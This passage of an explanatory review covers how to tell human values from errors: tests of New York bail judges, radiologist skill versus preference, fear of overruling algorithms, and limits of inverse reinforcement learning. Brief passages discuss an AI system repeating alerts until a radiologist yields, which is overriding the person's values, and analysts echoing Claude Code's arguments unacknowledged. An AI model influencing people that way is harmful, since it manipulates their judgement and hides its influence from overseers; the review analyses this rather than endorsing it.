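Suppose 45% of the defendants with bad records whom the strict judge released failed to appear. Some of them must have had a risk of at least 45%, so the judge's threshold must be 45% or higher. But the judge also detained people with clean records, of whom at most 30% would have failed to appear, so the threshold must be 30% or lower. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so whatever this judge values or noticed in court, they would have done better to detain more people with bad records and fewer with clean ones.

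### How New York judges did

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, at least 5,000 each. Sorting defendants by every recorded fact would have left only about four cases per group, even with all the city's judges pooled, so he sorted them into ten levels of predicted risk. The predictions came from an algorithm trained on other judges' cases.

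The table shows how many of the 25 judges failed, depending on which facts the test allows to affect their values. With 25 tests, some judges will fail by chance, and the last column corrects for this.

| Facts that may affect the judge's values | Failed | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

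The usual summary is that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share among these 25 judges is probably higher, because only one or two should have failed the test before the correction if all of them had predicted accurately, and 12 to 14 did. The data can't identify all the judges who make these mistakes, however, and the busiest judges may not be typical of the city's others.

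In New York, allowing leniency to vary with age, which made a large difference in Virginia, lowers the number of judges who fail after correction only from six to five, so the failures there need another explanation. Allowing more facts to affect values should make the test easier to pass, so the higher figures in the last row probably come from the different grouping of cases.

The judges who failed the test reacted too little to differences in risk. For example, if two groups of defendants have true risks of 80% and 20%, such a judge might act as if the risks were 67% and 33%. The choices show the degree of underreaction but not the judge's actual beliefs, because beliefs of 75% and 43% would give the same result on Rambachan's measure. The largest violations all involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, and most involved black defendants. A racial preference alone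 can't explain these failures, since the test lets each judge apply a different threshold to each race.

### What could still excuse the judges

A judge who fails the test may be predicting badly, or may have values that the researcher wrongly excluded. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) gives the example of family circumstances, which the records leave out. If a judge is reluctant to detain people who care for a sick relative, and these people also miss more court dates, the judge will release a high-risk group on purpose, and the test may count this as a mistake. A preference can explain a judge's apparent mistakes only if it favours people who are riskier than their other characteristics suggest, or disfavours people who are safer than those characteristics suggest. The Virginia judges showed that such preferences exist,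 but not all preferences meet this condition.

The choice of outcome matters more. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted missed court dates and new arrests as the same bad outcome, at least 64% of the judges failed. At least 20% failed when they treated missed dates, nonviolent crimes and violent crimes as separate outcomes that a judge might weigh differently. I would trust the lower figure, because few people think missing a hearing is as bad as committing a robbery.

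Rambachan's approach still assumes less than a direct comparison with an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the pooled decisions of all judges with those of one algorithm. Rambachan points out that this comparison reveals mistakes only if all judges have the same values and private information. Testing each judge separately doesn't require that assumption.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. The result depended on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date. If it is 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad (thresholds of 23% to 44%), replacing these judges completely brought no improvement or made things worse. Letting the algorithm decide only the cases with very high or very low predicted risk never did worse than the judges, and at best improved the outcome by 20%. Both estimates use the least favourable results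 consistent with the data. In the middle cases, where the test found no mistakes, the judges probably had useful private information. Partial replacement, the better option, is a form of deferral that people with different values can agree on.

These cases are more than a decade old, and New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the percentages may not describe its courts today.

### Skill or preference

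A judge can pass Rambachan's test and still predict poorly. The test allows for any amount of private information, including none, so a judge who learns nothing from the hearing passes if they use the recorded facts correctly. Two people can therefore also decide differently because they differ in skill, meaning how much they can learn about a case. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separate skill from preferences among radiologists.

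A calculation shows why this is necessary. Suppose 20% of the patients who get a chest X-ray have pneumonia, and two radiologists both count a miss as nine false alarms. They differ only in d′, the measure from signal detection theory of how well a reader can tell disease from normal tissue. If b is the share of patients with the disease and k is the cost of a miss in false alarms, the best threshold on the evidence is

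t = ln[(1 − b) ÷ (b × k)] ÷ d′

The table shows what happens if both use it.

| | Skilled radiologist (d′ = 2) | Less skilled radiologist (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 41% | 68% |
| Pneumonia cases missed | 8.0% | 9.5% |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses pneumonia far more often because a normal-looking image leaves this radiologist with more doubt. An observer who assumed the radiologists were equally skilled would conclude from the 68% that this one considers a miss as bad as about 50 false alarms, when the true figure is nine.

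Among equally skilled radiologists with similar patients, those who diagnose pneumonia more often should miss fewer cases. Here, the radiologist who diagnoses more cases also misses more, which a difference in values alone can't explain. This reasoning requires that X-rays are assigned to radiologists at random and that later records show which of the cleared patients had pneumonia.

A hospital that mistakes low skill for excessive caution can do harm. If it told the less skilled radiologist to diagnose pneumonia no more often than the skilled one, the share of cases missed would rise from 9.5% to about 29%. Training, or an AI system that supplies the missing information, would be better.

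Estimating how much of the variation comes from skill and how much from preferences requires stronger assumptions than Rambachan makes. According to Rambachan, Chan and colleagues assume that a doctor gives each kind of error the same weight for every patient and that the doctor's information has a particular statistical form. With those assumptions they can estimate a radiologist's skill and preferences, while Rambachan can only show that some judges made mistakes and put bounds on those mistakes. An AI system that has to predict its partner's next decision needs such estimates, so it depends on the stronger assumptions.

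### When overruling the system is costly

The private values discussed so far did not depend on what the AI system recommended, but in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) they do. A doctor who misses a disease after overruling a recommendation to treat may face an audit, whereas the same miss would have gone unnoticed if the system had made no recommendation. The doctor may also feel worse about it, since people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and the recommendation can set the point from which they measure losses.

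In the model, an error that goes against the recommendation has an extra cost for the person, Δ_miss for a miss and Δ_FA for a false alarm. The threshold then depends on the advice:

after "treat": c_FA ÷ (c_FA + c_miss + Δ_miss)

after "don't treat": (c_FA + Δ_FA) ÷ (c_FA + c_miss + Δ_FA)

The doctor who counts a miss as four false alarms has a threshold of 20%. If this doctor counts a miss against advice as nine false alarms, the threshold after "treat" falls to 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If the doctor counts a false alarm against advice as two ordinary ones, the threshold after "don't treat" rises to 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. When the advice is "treat" and the doctor, having taken it into account, puts a patient's risk at 15%, the patient gets treatment only because the doctor is afraid to overrule the system.

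When a doctor who fears an audit follows the system against their own private information, the patient loses the benefit of that information. In a log, this doctor looks the same as one who overestimates the system's accuracy, but feedback on how often the system is wrong would help only the second doctor. To help the first, the hospital would have to change the audits, for instance by reviewing misses whether or not the doctor had followed the advice.

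*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) provides some field evidence for this mechanism. It studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 50% more common in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges lose less of their reputation over a defendant's violent crime if they followed a recommendation. In the model, protection for following advice and punishment for overruling it shift the threshold in the same direction. An effect of this size is consistent with the Wisconsin trial, where the score had little effect overall, because marginal cases are the ones a small influence can change.

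### Why withholding advice can help

If a designer knows that people are afraid to overrule one of the recommendations, they can make the system give it less often. For example, if a doctor almost never overrules "treat", the system should reserve that recommendation for stronger evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this is the best response under certain regularity conditions. The designer can also let the system answer "don't know". The doctor then learns that the risk is intermediate and can decide without having to overrule a recommendation.

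An example from McLaughlin and Spiess lets us calculate both effects. The person and the system each get a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if their sum is at least 1. Suppose misses and false alarms are equally bad, and an error against advice feels three times as bad as any other error. The system recommends the safe action if its number is high and the risky action if it is low. In the last row, it outputs "don't know" when its number is in the middle third.

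| The system's advice | Errors if overruling has no extra cost | Errors if overruling is costly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know" | 8.3% | 9.7% |

Adding a "don't know" answer lowers the error rate by 5.9 percentage points when overruling carries a penalty and by 4.2 points when it doesn't. Most of the reduction comes from the extra information a third answer provides. If "don't know" put the same pressure on the person as the other two answers, the error rate would be 10.4%, so lifting that pressure accounts for only 0.7 points.

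Withholding is riskier if the system normally shows a precise risk score, because the person then loses that information. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that it can still help in borderline cases, where the score gives little guidance on which action is right but the person may read it as an instruction. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended hiding some uncertain predictions from radiologists, but their reason was that the radiologists combined the predictions badly with their own readings. A clinic could test which reason applies to its staff by removing the threat of an audit. If errors on borderline cases then disappear, it does not need to hide the scores.

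### When a misaligned assistant helps more

People sometimes fail to act on their own values even when nobody pressures them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, note that an algorithm built to replace a radiologist predicts the diagnoses that radiologists make in the moment, though its designers want the radiologists' considered judgement. Someone unsure of their own preferences may benefit from help in choosing, and the best helper does not always share those preferences.

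*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a driver, Alice, who has three routes to choose from. Alice truly prefers route 1, then route 2, then route 3, and only her favourite has any value to her. In 10% of cases she confuses the top two and ranks route 2 first, so when she chooses alone, she takes her true favourite 90% of the time. Suppose a navigation app now shows her only two of the routes, and she picks one.

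An app that ranks the routes in the same order as Alice shows her its top two, routes 1 and 2. She sometimes confuses these, so she still takes route 1 only 90% of the time. An app that ranks route 3 above route 2 shows her routes 1 and 3. She never confuses those, so she takes route 1 every time. The app with the different ranking is more useful because it happens to leave out the route she might have picked by mistake.

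The example also holds if Alice makes more than one kind of error. In the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, each pair of options in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is five, Alice finds route 1 in 81% of cases alone, 83% with the app that agrees with her, and 94% with the one that doesn't. She rarely confuses her first choice with her last, so she does best when the alternative is clearly worse.

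The result holds only if the assistant narrows down the options, keeps the person's favourite among them, and leaves the final choice to the person. An app that showed only routes 2 and 3 would leave Alice with nothing of value. The result also depends on which options the person confuses. If Alice confused routes 1 and 3 instead, the app that agreed with her would be the better one. Finally, the assistant's own mistakes must not do more harm than its help does good, which is easiest to guarantee when only the best option matters.

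I think "misaligned" makes this result sound more paradoxical than it is. Song and colleagues call an assistant aligned if it values the options as the person does, and it then simply shows the ones it ranks highest. An assistant designed to help Alice choose route 1, with information about which routes she confuses, would share her goal and still deliberately show her routes 1 and 3. The result is an argument against assistants that merely copy a person's ranking, but it gives no reason to want an assistant with different goals.

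Designing such an assistant for many people is harder, because leaving out a route may help one driver but remove another's favourite. Song and colleagues prove that the assistant with the highest average benefit always shows the same options. But in some populations, only an assistant that randomly varies its suggestions can make every type of person better off than they would be alone.

A short list also limits what the assistant can learn. If the app shows only routes 1 and 3, and Alice always takes route 1, her choices contain no information about how much she likes route 2. If roadworks then close route 1, the app can't infer from those choices whether she would prefer route 2 or route 3. To find out, it would have to show her route 2 at some point, or ask.

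## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Even if an AI system could predict exactly what a radiologist would do in every possible case, with every possible alert, those predictions alone would not show which decisions were mistakes. Rambachan's test of the New York judges avoided this problem by restricting in advance what a judge might value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without a restriction of this kind, any record of behaviour is compatible with any values.

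### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains everything about the person except their values, including skill, biases and tiredness. A pair of the two fits the record if

p(R) = π

where π is the person's policy, a full list of what they do in each situation.

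Suppose a radiologist accepts every strong alert and rejects every weak one. At least three pairs explain the rejections.

| Planner | Value of accepting a weak alert | Value of rejecting it | What would help the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest value | 0 | 1 | Hiding weak alerts |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest value | 0 | −1 | Overruling the rejections |
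| Indifferent: rejects weak alerts whatever their value | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes a difference |

For strong alerts, the first two pairs swap the values of accepting and rejecting. All three pairs then match every past decision and predict the same future ones, so watching the radiologist for longer can't separate them. The general theorem holds because any reward function, even one that rewards missing as many cancers as possible, fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour.

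An AI system that knows nothing about the planner can't choose a safe strategy either. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other −1, and the system doesn't know which is which. If it always picks the same action, it may lose 2 points compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average whichever action is better, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every strategy risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

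Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, which remains even if the planner is known. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. Suppose one doctor loses 1 point for ordering a test and gains 10 for a correct diagnosis. A second doctor gains 4 points for ordering the test, but then scores 5 points fewer than the first for the diagnosis that follows, whether it is right or wrong. Their totals are always the same, so they behave identically. If the hospital then assigns the diagnosis to somebody else, the first doctor will stop ordering tests and the second will order them for everyone.

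Watching people under changed conditions can therefore resolve the milder ambiguity, and so can knowing certain facts about their values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one such fact, that some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every situation. Changed conditions do not resolve the ambiguity between values and errors, because an indifferent planner can reproduce whatever the person does under the new conditions too.

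### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems to help here, since it would be strange to explain a radiologist's success at finding cancers by saying that she wants to miss them and fails every time. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

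The argument has two steps. First, any program that contains a fitting pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest fitting pair. Second, a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. For example, the program for the indifferent pair sets all values to zero and outputs the policy. The three pairs are therefore always at most a small constant more complex than the simplest fitting pair.

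The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to include how far each decision departs from what the person values, and the policy doesn't contain that information. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to include the strength of this effect for each person and product. Armstrong and Mindermann present this greater complexity as a conjecture, supported by the fact that people disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them.

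Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not rule out reversed values. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function in the true pair adds little length and leaves the behaviour the same. Small differences in length can still matter, because under the usual simplicity rule each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. If the minus signs took ten bits, the reversed pair would start out about 1,000 times less likely than the true one. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and in a language where "pick the worst" is as short as "pick the best", the reversed pair may be no longer than the true one.

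Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself.

### Good predictions, useless values

People work out what others want every day and often agree about it, which seems to contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this, and conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. The theorem therefore allows values to be inferred, but only with such assumptions.

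Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, showed that ordinary learning algorithms can end up with the strange explanations, so the problem can matter in practice. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes through small maps with good and bad squares, and inferred the value of each square at the same time.

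When Shah and colleagues made no assumption about rationality, the network and its inferred values correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal planner's moves after the walls had changed. A version that started from a near-rational planner predicted only 63.6%. But when they computed the best route for each version's inferred values, the version without assumptions earned 2.6% of the available reward, and the near-rational version earned 88.5%. The first network and its values predicted moves well in combination, but the values on their own didn't show what the simulated person wanted. A developer who chose between the versions by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one with the wrong values.

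The ambiguity also matters when an AI system can influence the person. Suppose it repeats weak alerts until the radiologist accepts them all. Either the radiologist has come to value accepting them, or the repetition has overridden values that haven't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest calling it an override when the system leads people to act badly by their own reward function, but we can't apply this definition unless we already know that function. The definition also has the odd consequence, which they acknowledge, that a system overrides a person's values if it could make them perfectly rational but doesn't.

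### Assuming a known bias

One way to separate values from errors is to specify in advance which errors people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people care much more about rewards that are very close in time. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. They choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the one-day delay reduces the value of the $110 to $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they value the first at about $3.44 and the second at about $3.23. When day 30 arrives, they switch and take the $100.

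In one example, a person goes out to eat three times, ending up at a doughnut shop twice and once reaching a vegetarian café by a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that counts choices would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the detour as random. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café, because the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to count as agreement.

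The model treats the undiscounted value as what the person really wants, and the temptation of a nearby doughnut as the error. The three trips don't support this over the opposite view, that the person loves doughnuts and feels guilty about it. Evans and colleagues judge their model by whether people's conclusions match the model's, so they rely on the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

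Each type of error added to the model makes more values compatible with the same behaviour. When participants didn't know how well informed the walker was, they often attributed the detour to a false belief. For example, they suggested that the walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

### Assuming near-rationality or known values

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid specifying any bias in advance. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and this alone doesn't rule out reversed values. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the AI system already has information about what the person values in some of the tasks, in this case 7,000 out of 8,000.

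They tested both on simulated planners, some of which were shortsighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. Half the planners also made random errors. The table gives the share of the available reward that an AI system earned by acting on the values it inferred. Each column averages the results for six planners.

| What the AI system assumes about the person | No random errors | Random errors |
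|---|---|---|
| Always chooses best | 87% | 47% |
| Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Near-rational, biases learned | 87% | 86% |
| Values known in most tasks, biases learned | 87% | 92% |
| Always chooses best, with exact planning | 96% | 48% |

Starting from near-rationality did about as well as the better of the two standard assumptions in each column. The network had mainly learned whether the person made random errors, and little about their systematic biases. Known values helped more, raising the score to about 98% for planners who were prone to temptation and also made random errors, compared with about 76% under Boltzmann choice.

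The last row replaces the neural network with an exact calculation. For people without random errors, it did better than any of the learning methods, even though it assumed no bias and most of these people were biased. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was larger than the gain from learning biases, though better networks would reduce that loss.

If a system assumes that people are nearly rational, it looks for the values that make a person's choices seem most sensible and counts whatever those values can't explain as error. It may therefore mistake a large, consistent bias for a value. If a radiologist rejects nearly all alerts because they falsely believe the alerts are unreliable, the explanation that makes them look most rational is that they dislike recalls.

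When a person's values are treated as known, somebody has decided what the person wants in the training tasks, and any departure from that counts as an error. A hospital could create such tasks by paying radiologists to classify old scans, with a fixed penalty for each miss. It would then have to assume that they make the same errors in the clinic, where they care about more than the payment.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops the assumption that the person is near-rational from the start. Instead, the person improves with practice while the AI system tries to infer their reward function. The paper proves that this can work for some kinds of learner and shows that no guarantee is possible for others. The approach assumes that practice removes mistakes. A radiologist who slowly gets into the habit of accepting every alert would violate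 this assumption, because their later decisions would be worse than their earlier ones.

### Speech, response times and second thoughts

The theorem also covers a radiologist's explanation of why they rejected an alert, because speech is behaviour too. A planner can produce misleading explanations as easily as misleading choices. To learn from explanations, an AI system has to assume that people know their reasons and report them honestly. The analysts who worked with Claude Code often repeated the agent's arguments as their own without mentioning the agent, so people's stated reasons can leave out an important influence.

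Interpreting response times also requires an assumption. If people take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, a rejection after two seconds shows a stronger preference than one after a minute. But a radiologist who is tired, or who has seen a "normal" tag, may also answer within two seconds.

A hospital could show the radiologist the same case again the next morning and treat the second answer as the true preference. This assumes that a rested, considered judgement should count for more than a quick one. Most people would accept this assumption, but considered judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some change their view of what is rational after hearing an argument.

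*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar idea for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot directs the person's attention to features they seem to have neglected, then asks for new demonstrations and treats them as more reliable about those features. Where the earlier demonstrations differ from the new ones, the robot therefore treats the earlier ones as mistaken. Asking a radiologist about a cluster of calcium specks could similarly show whether they overlooked it or saw it and decided not to recall the woman. But the question might also persuade the radiologist that the specks matter more than they do.

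Another source of evidence is how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. She would reach the same call through a different calculation in each case. If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code but would still have to assume that a variable called "probability of winning" means what its name suggests, and the human brain has no such labels.

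### Unwilling or unable?

Someone who never does something may dislike it or may be unable to do it. A commuter who never takes the night bus looks like someone who dislikes it if the data don't show that the bus has stopped running. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, warns that a learned reward function can absorb the effects of constraints and beliefs that the model leaves out.

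Whether someone avoids an option because they can't take it or because they dislike it matters when conditions change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two routes. The direct route is worth 10 points and the detour 9, but a traveller always takes the detour. Either something blocks the direct route, or the traveller dislikes it by more than 1 point, say 1.5. If the detour's value then drops to 8, a traveller who merely dislikes the direct route will switch to it, since 10 − 1.5 is 8.5, while one who can't use it will stay on the detour.

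Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a person's constraints from their behaviour. A typical method starts with no constraints and calculates how a person with a given reward function would act. If the calculated behaviour includes something the person never does, the method marks it as forbidden and calculates again, until the result matches the person's behaviour.

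Most of these methods assume that the reward function is known. Without that assumption, a strong enough dislike would explain the avoidance as well as a constraint would. The methods also look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the behaviour, because otherwise everything the person happened not to do would count as impossible.

Many also assume that people sometimes choose worse options, as in Boltzmann choice. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presented an early method of this type. With a precision of 1, a traveller without constraints or dislikes would take the direct route on 73% of trips, and would avoid it ten times in a row only about once in 500,000 attempts. Ten detours are strong evidence that something is keeping the traveller away. But a dislike worth 5 points would produce ten detours in a row 83% of the time, so the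 trips alone are only weak evidence for a blockage over a dislike. To tell the two apart, the method has to assume that the AI system already knows the traveller's dislikes.

Even when the reward function is known, matching an expert's behaviour does not guarantee inferring the right constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most tested methods imitated the expert well but inferred constraints clearly different from the true ones. The inferred constraints were usually too broad, so an AI system that relied on them would avoid some safe options.

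Liu and colleagues note that inferring rewards and constraints together makes the ambiguity worse. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) reduces it by comparing several people. It assumes that hard constraints are the same for everybody, so it attributes any remaining differences between people to their preferences. If no radiologist in a clinic ever orders an MRI scan, the method would infer a constraint, but if only one avoids MRI, it would infer a preference. It would be wrong if that one radiologist were a junior who isn't allowed to order MRI scans, or if everyone in the clinic avoided them because they disliked the paperwork.

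Some constraints are also values. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a user's preferences as constraints that experts impose on themselves. A doctor who refuses on principle to operate without consent will still refuse if the alternative gets worse, so the refusal works like a constraint in the two-route example. It is still one of the doctor's values, and an AI system that treated it as an obstacle to remove would do harm.

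### What a wrong human model costs

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, but leaving out human limits also causes problems. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that AI agents trained only with other AI agents perform poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks. The practical question is how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred values.

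Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that for any data on continuous actions, such as steering, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose values are far from the inferred ones. They construct this person by adding a quirk. If the person has one particular set of values, they strongly favour an extremely narrow range of actions around each recorded action. The ranges are so narrow that the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it makes the recorded actions much better evidence for those values. This is a worst case, because a real person is unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points that an observer happened to record.

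Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the model and the person both respond to values in a sufficiently regular way, then

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with the same values. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on values. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the typical error is at most 0.2. The regularity condition roughly means that once an option becomes less attractive as values change, it can't become more attractive again as they change further in the same direction. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though the condition seems natural.

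The bound can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D for a person who is more shortsighted than the model assumes. With two possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.90 instead of the assumed 0.95, the limit is 40, which guarantees almost nothing.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad, where the AI system had to infer the pad's position. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and mixed it into the AI system's human model in increasing proportions. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. It had to be small at the end, when the model was the imitation itself, so the useful finding is that it fell without sudden jumps.

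This bound does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct human model would single out one reward function. Their D also compares the model with a person whose values are known. An anti-rational model can predict a radiologist's choices perfectly if it is paired with reversed values, but given the radiologist's true values, it predicts the opposite of what they do, so its D is large. Developers therefore cannot measure D from behaviour alone, and to rely on the bound they need some tasks in which people's values are known.

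*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) applies a stricter standard, under which an error in the human model is acceptable only if the AI system still identifies exactly the right actions as best, given unlimited data. A model in which people always choose the best option tolerates no error. Boltzmann choice tolerates many kinds of random error, because the person only has to choose the best action most often and every other action sometimes. It fails when a bias makes the wrong choice the usual one, as with someone who prefers the café but mostly ends up eating doughnuts. If the AI system must also rank all possible policies correctly, Boltzmann choice tolerates only a wrong precision.

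None of the standard models can reliably infer a person's values if it assumes the wrong discount rate or is wrong about what each action leads to. Suppose a person takes 1 point now instead of 3 points in two years because they halve the value of a reward for each year of delay, so the 3 points feel like 0.75. An AI system that assumes they multiply by 0.9 each year will conclude that the later reward is worth at most 1.23 points to them. If their impatience is a mistake, the system will then help them repeat it.

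*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures distances between reward functions. It shows that, for a very wide class of human models, accurate inference is no longer guaranteed if there is even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, the assumed effects of actions or the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate had earlier expected nearly correct assumptions to give nearly correct results.

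This result is compatible with the bound of Hong and colleagues because the two analyses allow different sets of values. Hong and colleagues describe values with parameters that the correct model would identify, such as the position of a landing pad. A clinic is closer to this case if it only wants to know how many needless recalls a radiologist considers as bad as one missed cancer. The 2024 analysis covers much more general reward functions, many of which produce almost the same behaviour. A system that tries to learn everything the radiologist cares about is closer to that case.

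### When a known bias helps

Errors can even make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person who could reach one of two rewards but would risk falling into a hole. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward they prefer, so an observer can't infer their preference. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

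In screening, a known bias can also make a radiologist's values easier to infer. Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of cancer. A radiologist who considers a missed cancer 9 times as bad as a needless recall will recall anyone they think has more than a 10% chance of cancer. If they consider it 24 times as bad, the threshold is 4%. An accurate radiologist will recall this woman in either case, so we can't tell which view they hold. But a radiologist who is known to underestimate such risks, and puts hers at 6%, will recall her only if they consider a missed cancer 24 times as bad, so we can tell from their decision which view they hold.

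This works only if the AI system knows about the bias. If it assumes that the radiologist's estimates are accurate, it will infer from a decision not to recall at 30% that they consider a miss at most 2.3 times as bad as a needless recall, when the true figure is 9. Chan and colleagues likewise found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice can distort the inferred values more than the person's irrationality does.

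## Planning with a partner whose condition and values are hidden

Past behaviour can't show whether a radiologist rejects alerts because of tiredness, bias or values, but an AI system still has to decide what to do about the next alert. It can consider several explanations, weigh them by how well they predict the radiologist's past decisions, and look for actions that would help tell them apart. What it can learn this way depends on how its model of the radiologist represents tiredness and bias.

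### Five ways to represent a limit

| Representation | What it predicts | Data it needs | What the AI system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The person never goes past the limit, whatever is at stake | Occasions when going past it would clearly have paid | Plan within the limit, or remove it if it is only an obstacle |
| Cost of effort in the objective | More care when more is at stake | Decisions or reading times at several levels of stakes | Make checking easier, and save attention for cases where errors do most harm |
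| Distorted belief update | Errors in a consistent direction, even after rest | The same person's probability estimates with and without advice | Change what it shows and when, and give feedback |
| Hidden state | Errors that depend on what came before, such as a bad run that ends after a break | Decisions in order, with times and breaks | Take over cases, suggest a break, or ask again later |
| Plain noise | Errors in any direction, mostly between options of similar value | Repeated decisions on similar cases | Give little weight to any single decision, and get a second reading |

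Suppose a clinic announces that it will audit the last ten scans of the day. A radiologist who was saving effort will read those scans more carefully. One who has only 20 seconds per scan cannot read them more carefully, and one who underestimates how reliable the alerts are will keep rejecting them just as confidently.

Treating a person's errors as plain noise is the simplest approach because the system has to estimate only one number, the precision. But this model, Boltzmann choice, always makes the better option at least as likely as the worse one, so it can't represent a person who usually picks the worse option.

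### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested this weakness with a robot arm that helped people stack cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it earned 21 on average. Boltzmann choice predicts that people will build the unstable tower at least half the time, but in the laboratory they built the stable one in 75% of trials.

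The alternative model was cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses on a curved scale and give small probabilities too much weight. To see the effect of the curve alone, suppose a person values points at their square root. The certain 20 points are then worth about 4.5 to them, and a 20% chance of 105 points is worth about 2, so they build the stable tower.

A robot using this model reached for cups that the person was not about to take. Ten people built a final tower with each version of the robot. They finished faster with the risk-aware version, and its arm travelled a shorter distance because it had to change course less often. The participants only marginally preferred working with the risk-aware version.

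The risk-aware model also matched people's choices much more closely, but this is weak evidence for it, because it has several extra parameters and Kwon and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same choices they had fitted it to. They acknowledge that a robot with little data could overfit. The evidence against the plain noise model is stronger, because no setting of its one parameter could have produced the result.

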